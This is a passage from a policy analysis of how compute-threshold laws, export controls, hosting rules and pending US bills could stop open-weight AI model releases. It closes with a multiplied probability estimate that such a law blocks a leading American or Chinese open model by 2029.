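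California already has a rule for such sites, although it concerns labelling, not frontier risk. From January 1, 2027, a site that offers model weights to Californians may not "knowingly make available" a system that fails to place the hidden labels the state's AI Transparency Act requires to identify images, video and audio as AI-generated, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). The rule has no compute threshold, so it covers small image generators as well as large ones, but a model that produces only text should have nothing to label.

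The labelling duty originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, which took effect on September 30, 2026, removed that limit, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes. A student who publishes an image model may now have the same labelling duty as Google, and Hugging Face cannot knowingly host the model without the labels. Anyone with the weights can often remove the labelling step, so it is unclear what a compliant open image model would look like.

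The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and the text doesn't define a violation for a hosting site. Hosting a forbidden model would cost $5,000 if each model counts once, but $50 million after 10,000 downloads if each download counts. A cautious site might remove any model whose developer had not promised compliance. A legislature could copy this design for frontier models by forbidding sites to host any whose developer had ignored the safety law. It could then act against Moonshot's releases without having to collect anything from Moonshot.

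Cloud companies are probably a more effective target than download sites, at least for the largest models. Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion parameters take up about 1,390 gigabytes at four bits each, so holding them in memory requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most small businesses would rather rent access from a company that has the hardware. If American cloud companies could not offer K3, most of its potential American users would have no practical way to run it, even though the weights remained public. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes at the same precision and runs on a good home computer, so a rule for cloud companies would barely affect it.

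The effect of a sanction would also depend on the model's licence. Companies that want to sell K3 as a service must first make a deal with Moonshot, so a sanction that barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot would also end lawful hosting of K3 in the United States. DeepSeek, however, published V4 Pro under the MIT licence, which lets anyone host it without asking.

However, the main American sanctions statute does not let the president block imports of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to halt restrictions on TikTok, but no court has decided whether it covers model weights.

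### What export controls can do

Export controls can stop a developer from sending weights abroad before it publishes them. After publication they are of little use, because people abroad can already have copies and American export rules generally do not apply to freely available information. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, since American chip controls slow the training of the next Chinese model whether or not its developer plans to publish it.

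The Biden administration tried to control weights directly in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licences to export the weights of certain closed models, starting at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, but did not restrict published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the largest published one, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The threshold would therefore have risen as developers published models trained with more compute. If xAI had published Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, every closed model below that figure would have become exportable without a licence.

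Companies that built closed models on open ones needed no licence if their own training used no more than 10^25 FLOP or 10% of the training compute, whichever was higher. The startup in the earlier example, which fine-tuned a model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, would have been far below that limit.

This rule gave developers a reason to publish, because a company with a model above 10^26 FLOP needed licences to send the weights abroad unless it released them to everyone. The drafters presumably thought that few companies would give away such an expensive product to avoid applying for licences. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. That August, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, indicated that the government opposed export controls on open weights, as Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported.

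Ten months later the same administration used export law against closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

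The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. A ban on an open model would be even harder to sustain if the model only matched what Chinese developers had already published.

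A letter like this could stop an American open release without a new statute or a compute threshold. If Commerce sent one to Amazon the week before Amazon planned to publish a model, Amazon would probably wait. Lawyers dispute whether using a model on someone else's server is an export, but sending the weights to a foreign country looks much more like one.

Amazon could reply that publishing information takes it outside export law, and that requiring a licence to publish violates the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code is protected speech, partly because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That precedent supports publishing weights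 less strongly than publishing source code, because people don't read weights for ideas.

### Staying below the threshold

A developer can also avoid a threshold by training a smaller model. The developer of the example model could cut active parameters from 50 billion to 36 billion and training tokens from 40 trillion to 30 trillion. If reinforcement learning remained the same share of training compute, the total compute would fall from 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.7 × 10^24, just under the European threshold.

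That is a cut of about 46% in compute. Moonshot claims that K3 used training compute 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did a year earlier. At that rate of improvement, the smaller model would be roughly as capable as one of the original size designed about eight months earlier. That is a serious loss when open models trail closed ones by only months, though many users would never notice it.

The same gains lower the cost of reaching a given capability. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $17.5 million at the chip price assumed earlier. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year and chip prices stay the same, a developer could match the result for $7 million after one year. After two years, it would take 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and cost $2.8 million. A fixed threshold therefore delays open models of a given capability but does not prevent them. The delay may be worthwhile to a legislator who wants defenders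 to have time to prepare.

Staying under a fixed threshold puts a developer at a greater disadvantage each year if rivals keep increasing their compute. Suppose a rival trains the full-sized example model now and increases its compute 4.6-fold over the next year. It would then be using about 8.5 times as much compute as the developer below the threshold. That developer would need about 28 months to match the rival's new model through efficiency gains alone.

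These figures could be much too pessimistic. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 six months later with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell at a steady 2.5-fold a year, that reduction would have taken nearly five years. Some developers evidently waste a lot of compute, and a skilled team could lose far less capability by limiting its compute than the average suggests.

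Distillation reduces the loss further, because a small model can learn from a large, unpublished one. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from the closed Muse Spark and released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). Even if Glimmer uses all of its 30 billion parameters for every token, it would have needed about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so its own training very probably fell below the threshold.

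The European rules would not count the compute used to train Muse Spark toward Glimmer's total, but New York's RAISE Act would cover Glimmer if Muse Spark met that law's compute and cost tests. Distilled models tend to keep the skills their developers focus on, such as programming, but lose some of the teacher's wider factual knowledge because they have less room to store it.

### Why Alibaba and Meta closed their best models, then opened some

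Alibaba kept its largest models closed for almost a year after the European duties began. According to the newsletter AI Central, the company started withholding weights in September 2025, when it launched Qwen3-Max, and made three more closed releases within three days in spring 2026. Alibaba said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable for paying customers.

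The EU AI Act's duties, which began in August 2025, cannot account for all of Alibaba's closed models. Alibaba had already kept an earlier flagship, Qwen2.5-Max, closed in January 2025, before the duties applied to anyone. One of the three spring releases was an image generator, which takes far less training than a leading language model and would very probably fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Alibaba's wish to charge for that model can explain why it was closed, but the threshold cannot.

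Alibaba then reversed course with Qwen3.8-Max. It unveiled the model on August 2, 2026, the day the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, and published the weights within a week. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls it the first model in the Max series with downloadable weights and presents it as an answer to Kimi K3. But Alibaba limited the open version to text.

The model has 2.4 trillion parameters. Training it took about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, if it uses the same share of its parameters per token as K3 and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3-Max. By that estimate, Alibaba's largest model was above the European threshold, and the company released its weights just as breaking the rules became expensive. Competition with Moonshot seems to have mattered more to Alibaba than the law did.

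Meta's policy changes are harder to interpret. In an essay on July 30, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg cited new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. European duties took effect three days later. When Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the release a pivot from the company's open-source strategy.

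Safety may have been part of the reason Meta turned towards closed models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* discusses this shift and quotes an assessment that a model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". But Meta also had money at stake. It had spent billions of dollars on a new research group, and its shares rose 6% on the day it launched Muse Spark.

Meta may have returned to open weights with Glimmer in August to regain momentum after its models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, Fortune (2026) suggests. Patience sees the release as a way to get Meta's AI onto other companies' devices. Neither explanation involves a compute threshold. Zuckerberg did complain about policy in an accompanying essay, but the example Fortune gives is that American developers have worse access to training data than their Chinese rivals.

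Ordinary competition roughly explains how both companies behaved. A company keeps the weights of its best model private if it thinks customers will pay for it, and gives something away to win developers when it is falling behind. Moonshot is a partial exception because it publishes its best work, but it lacks the chips to serve everyone, and its licence lets it charge other companies that serve its models.

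Governments can also ask developers to keep a model closed. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including some unreleased ones. The talks did not stop Alibaba and Z.ai from publishing large models the next month. A company that agreed to such a request might never disclose it.

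### Telling the causes apart

When a developer changes its behaviour close to a legal date, the timing is evidence that the law influenced it. Timing alone is now weak evidence, because every decision since August 2025 has come after the European duties began. The company's earlier behaviour helps show whether the law made a difference. Alibaba had already kept a flagship model closed before the duties began, and this is better evidence than any statement would be that the AI Act did not cause its later decisions to keep weights closed.

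Compute can also mislead, because a company that keeps its best models closed to sell them will tend to have closed models above the threshold and open ones below it, even if the threshold has no effect. There would be more specific signs of an effect, such as models trained with just less compute than the threshold, or a planned release that a developer cancels after learning that the model's training compute had crossed it. A threshold would give nobody a reason to close a model far below it.

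A company's stated reason is more credible when it is awkward or risky to give. A company lobbying against a bill has an incentive to blame regulation, and citing safety makes a commercial decision sound responsible. Alibaba's explanation, that it wanted people to pay, is more credible because it doesn't make the company look good. If a company warned shareholders that a law had forced it to cancel a release, that would be strong evidence, because executives can be sued for misleading investors.

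Another way to judge whether a threshold kept a model closed is to check whether the developer also withheld it where no threshold applies. If a company publishes a model for Americans but refuses Europeans a licence, some European rule is probably responsible. Meta did this with its multimodal Llama models, though they were too small for the threshold to be the reason. Withholding a model everywhere is weaker evidence that a threshold wasn't responsible, because weights cross borders and a company afraid of one country's law might not publish them anywhere. An American developer also cannot easily escape American law by publishing from abroad.

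| Decision | Timing | Training compute | Stated or reported reason | Where it applied | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max closed, September 2025 | One month after EU duties began, but an earlier Max model was closed too | Above 10^25 | Best models reserved for paying customers | Everywhere | Revenue |
| Muse Spark closed, April 2026 | Eight months after EU duties began | Unknown | Safety | Everywhere | Competition, possibly safety |
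| Qwen3.8-Max opened, August 2026 | Within a week of EU enforcement powers | Probably above 10^25 | Answer to Kimi K3 | Everywhere | Competition |
| Muse Wonder closed, October 2026 | Two months after EU enforcement powers | Unknown | Safety and capabilities | Everywhere | Safety and competition |

A convincing case against a threshold would look different from all four. Suppose Amazon has published several models above 10^26 FLOP when a licensing law takes effect. Two months later, it cancels the release of a finished model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, publishes a sibling trained with 9 × 10^25, and tells shareholders it could not get approval for the larger one. The timing, the compute and the stated reason would all point to the law, so the lack of a comparison with other countries would hardly matter.

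A developer's safety policy and the law can also jointly cause it to keep a model's weights closed. In February 2025, before SB 53 took its final form, Meta voluntarily published a framework under which it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk level until it had reduced the risk. SB 53 now fines large developers that break their frameworks. If Meta wanted to publish a high-risk model above 10^26 FLOP and held back only because of the fine, the threshold would have helped keep the model closed, even if Meta truthfully said that it was following its safety policy.

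## Estimating the chance that a draft becomes law and stops a release

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any federal bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce their bills and restart the committee process. A discussion draft has no formal status and will not lapse, so its sponsors can introduce it in the new Congress.

| Draft | Sponsors | Position in early December 2026 | Effect of the new Congress |
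|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Introduced in the House | Lapses |
| FRONTIER Act, revised text | Trahan | Revision published | Must start again in the House |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Discussion draft | Nothing to lapse |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Announced December 3 | Must start again in the Senate |
| Duty-of-care bill | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, in talks | No published text | Nothing to lapse |
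| Anthropic's draft | None announced | Leaked, under revision | Nothing to lapse |

The SAFE AI Act is moving fastest. Its sponsors released an outline on November 19 and the full text on December 2, according to a notice carried by Targeted News Service. Beyer said in a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office that they were already working with the committees that would handle the bill.

The Senate's duty-of-care talks looked more promising in September than they do now. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a plan that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block some releases, with federal courts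 involved.

The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had not settled how much power the government would have and were fighting over who would run the safety tests. Cruz had already cancelled one committee session on the subject to concentrate on child safety. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress on December 4, none of which came from these talks.

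Stan also reports that the Senate bill would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities". If the final text measured capability directly, Congress could pass a strong AI law without a compute threshold. If that law stopped a release, it would matter just as much to open developers, but a compute threshold would not be the cause.

### What the change of control does

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. Trahan, Beyer and Jacobs will then be in the House majority, and Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Cruz as its chair. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) sets out six principles for legislation. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate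 frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) lists mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers among them. Continuous testing of an open model could cover only the developer's own copy.

President Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes until his term ends in January 2029. To override him, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto leaves room only for light regulation, because the administration has said that is what it wants. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome that result.

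Judging by the administration's actions, a veto is less certain than its statements suggest. The MONITOR Act would largely write the administration's current practice into law. All three current bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which the president controls, and Trump might well sign a bill that gave his own officials more power.

The dispute over state laws may be harder to settle. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety advocacy group, opposed the June draft's three-year block on state laws. ARI ran advertisements against the block in Trahan's home state, and its president called it a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. In September ARI (2026) and allied groups told Senate leaders that they would expect at least binding government standards, independent audits and freedom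 for states to go further.

The Senate negotiators' plan and Anthropic's draft would both override some state laws, while the three December bills would not. Companies gain a lot from following one federal law instead of several state laws, so a bill that leaves state laws in place has less industry support and probably fewer Republican votes. But a bill that overrides them could lose the support of the Democrats who now control the agenda. This conflict seems the most likely way for a popular bill to fail without anyone voting against AI safety.

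California could act before Congress. Its legislature usually finishes the year's bills in September, and a new law normally takes effect the following January, so SB 27 could apply from January 2028 if the next governor signed it. The bill would add another compute threshold, but it restricts AI research and does not require approval to publish a model, so it would give developers little new reason to withhold weights.

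### When the duties would begin

The SAFE AI Act's standards would start to apply 18 months after the bill became law. They would apply by the end of 2029 only if the president signed the bill, or Congress overrode a veto, by about June 30, 2028. If the next president signed it on taking office in January 2029, the standards would begin in July 2030.

The emergency power would take effect almost at once, and during the wait it would be the only part of the act likely to stop a release. It is meant for immediate dangers, so it would be unlikely to be used against an open model that matched models people could already download.

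The FRONTIER Act could affect developers sooner, since its July text gives the Under Secretary only 180 days to write some of the main rules. But Roll Call reports that the June draft would have ended CAISI's powers three years after enactment. If Congress combined that expiry date with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, CAISI could enforce the standards for only 18 months. A developer refused permission to publish might then wait for the powers to expire, though its model would be badly out of date by then.

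### Forecasts and base rates

Published forecasts contain little about a compute-threshold law in particular. In June, ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the Obernolte–Trahan draft unlikely to get out of committee or pass the House, because of opposition from industry and members of Congress. That opinion predates the summer's AI incidents and the election, so it deserves less weight now.

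The stock market is a less precise guide. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, according to Smith, who connects the fall to the new balance of power in Congress. But investors were also thinking about data centers and much else, so the fall is not a basis for estimating the chance that one kind of bill becomes law.

An ordinary bill is very unlikely to become law. The FRONTIER Act is H.R. 9925, and the House numbers its bills in order, so members had introduced nearly 10,000 by July 2026. The previous Congress enacted 274 laws in two years. At that rate, there would be fewer than three laws for every hundred House bills, and counting Senate bills would lower the ratio further.

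This base rate is too low for the question here, and a reasonable starting point is well above 3%. Members of Congress introduce many bills only to make a point, but these bills have sponsors in both parties or cover a subject that senior committee members want to legislate on. Only one of the several bills has to pass, and Congress often passes a measure by attaching it to a larger bill, such as the annual defense authorization.

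Recent experience is a reason not to set the estimate too high, because strong, bipartisan alarm over the summer's incidents did not produce a law that autumn. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill in mid-September. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but warned that it might take time. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one about electricity costs.

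### What would count as a yes

A forecast is useful only if people can later agree on whether it came true. The estimate below is for a new federal law, since the existing European and Californian thresholds have not caused any withdrawal that outsiders can trace. The answer is yes if all of these things happen:

- By December 31, 2029, a federal law with a compute threshold is in force and covers a model that a developer has finished training.
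- The developer had planned to publish that model's weights by the same date, according to its public statements or documents that later come out.
- The weights are still unpublished a year after the planned date.
- A refusal of approval, a government or court order under the law, a statement to shareholders or similar evidence shows that the developer would have published without the law.

The one-year wait distinguishes a withdrawal from an ordinary delay, but nobody could settle a case that began in late 2029 until late 2030.

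An export-control letter that stopped Amazon from publishing would not count, nor would a Chinese order to Alibaba. If Meta trained a smaller model from the start to avoid the law, that would not count either, although the law would have changed what the public received. Outsiders would have no finished model as evidence and could only guess what Meta would have built otherwise.

The fourth requirement will miss withdrawals that companies never explain. If half of all withdrawals left good evidence, an 8% chance of a withdrawal would mean only a 4% chance that public evidence would support a yes.

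### Multiplying the four probabilities

The calculation uses the four conditions from the beginning. The table's two columns of assumptions are illustrations, not forecasts. The last two columns are estimates for a leading open model that an American or a Chinese developer plans to publish by the end of 2029.

| Condition | Lower assumptions | Higher assumptions | American developer | Chinese developer |
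|---|---|---|---|---|
| A federal law with a compute threshold is in force | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The law covers the model | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| It imposes a duty that the open release cannot meet | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The developer withholds the weights | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| All four | 5% | 30% | 7% | 0.6% |

The two sets of assumptions differ only moderately at each step, yet one result is six times the other. The largest difference is in the third condition, where the higher figure is double the lower one. The second largest is in the chance of a law, where the higher figure is 1.75 times the lower one. Disagreement about whether a particular model crosses the threshold changes the result by less than a third, though it gets much of the public attention.

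The 0.35 for a law in force comes from multiplying two guesses, which gives 36%. The first is a 45% chance that Congress enacts a frontier AI law whose main duties begin by the end of 2029. The second is an 80% chance that such a law uses a compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both use one, but a bill from the Senate talks might not.

American developers can already afford to train above 10^26 FLOP, so a law at either common threshold would probably cover their best open model by 2029. The probability is 0.8 rather than 1 because the law might set a higher threshold or exempt open weights, or a company might publish only smaller models.

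The third figure depends on what kind of law passes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the law includes licensing or binding safety standards, and that a leading open model would fail to meet those requirements 60% of the time. Otherwise, suppose the law relies on reports, audits and emergency orders, and would stop the same model only 10% of the time. The total is (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.1), or 0.3. A power to block models counts only if officials would use it against this one.

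A mild law is more likely to pass than a strict one because it would need Republican votes and the president's signature. Multiplying the 60% from the strictest draft by the chance that Congress passes any law at all would therefore give too high an estimate. Robinson's warning about the SAFE AI Act, for instance, could be right about the draft and still be a poor forecast of what Congress will enact.

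Large American companies would very probably obey a refusal, since they have staff, customers and government contracts in the United States. The remaining 20% covers successful lawsuits, officials who relent within the year, and developers who later pass the test.

#### When one event moves several conditions

A serious attack carried out with an open model would make a law both more likely and stricter. Judging each condition separately can miss this. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such an attack in the next two years. If it happened, the probabilities of the four conditions might be 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, which multiply to about 45%. Without it, they might be 0.3, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.8, which multiply to about 5%.

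Each condition's probability, averaged over the two cases, is almost the same as in the American column, where the product was 7%. But the weighted average of the two cases' products is about 9%. The chance that a draft becomes law and stops the release of an American developer's leading open model therefore seems to be between 5% and 10%. Roughly half of that chance depends on a disaster that probably will not happen.

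The chance that at least one American developer withholds a model is not much higher. If four companies had such models and decided independently, the table's figures would give about 10% instead of 7%. All four decisions would depend on the same law and the same strict duty, and the chance of having both is 0.35 × 0.3, or 10.5%. Adding more companies cannot raise the overall chance above 10.5% unless officials treat their models differently.

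#### Why the Chinese figure is so low

The chance that an American law passes is the same for Chinese developers, but they have less reason to obey it. The estimate for coverage is 0.6 because they will reach 10^26 FLOP later and because it is unclear whether giving weights away counts as American commerce. The estimate for withholding is 0.1 rather than zero because a company like Moonshot might decide that access to American customers is worth more than publishing its next model.

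That figure could be too low if Congress targeted the cloud companies that host Chinese models. Moonshot has a real American business to lose, so it might withhold weights in half of those cases, which would raise the total to about 3%. A lab with no American revenue would still publish its weights.

### What should change the estimate

The sponsors' choices in January 2027 will give early evidence about the first condition. The 0.35 estimate should rise if Obernolte or another senior Republican joins Trahan's revised bill, or if Cantwell and Cruz introduce one together. It should fall if there is a clear veto threat or if committees spend another year holding hearings without voting. If a bill with the SAFE AI Act's delay were still unsigned in July 2028, its standards could no longer apply by the deadline, and only its emergency power could stop a release in time.

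The probability of the second condition depends on the thresholds in the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would almost certainly cover an American flagship model, and it would raise the probability for a Chinese flagship even more. An exemption for open weights would bring the probability close to zero whatever the threshold, and so would a rule that let officials keep raising the threshold above the compute used to train open models.

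The chance of the third condition, a duty that open weights cannot meet, should change most when Congress chooses between the drafts. If Trump signed the MONITOR Act, that chance would rise to 0.6 and the chance of a law to perhaps 0.95. With the other American figures unchanged, the result would be about 36%. If he signed Anthropic's draft instead, its 10^25 threshold would cover nearly every leading open model, but the chance of such a duty might fall to 0.05. The result would then be about 4%, which is lower than today's figure, with no law in place.

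Anthropic's draft might even protect open releases from other parts of the government. According to Stanciuc, it would allow only the Commerce Department to suspend a model, and only through a court. Depending on how judges read that clause, it could stop the government from using an export-control letter to hold back an American open model.

After a law passes, the testing rules will matter more than the statute. If CAISI announced that it would remove safeguards from open models before testing them for hacking ability, the third figure should rise sharply. If CAISI then approved a leading open model tested this way, the figure should fall, since other companies could copy what the model's developer had done.

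The fourth condition will be hard to judge until a developer has been refused permission to release a model. Amazon or Meta might sue, and an early ruling that publishing weights is protected speech would lower the estimate for American companies. For Chinese companies, the most informative event would be one of them paying an American penalty.
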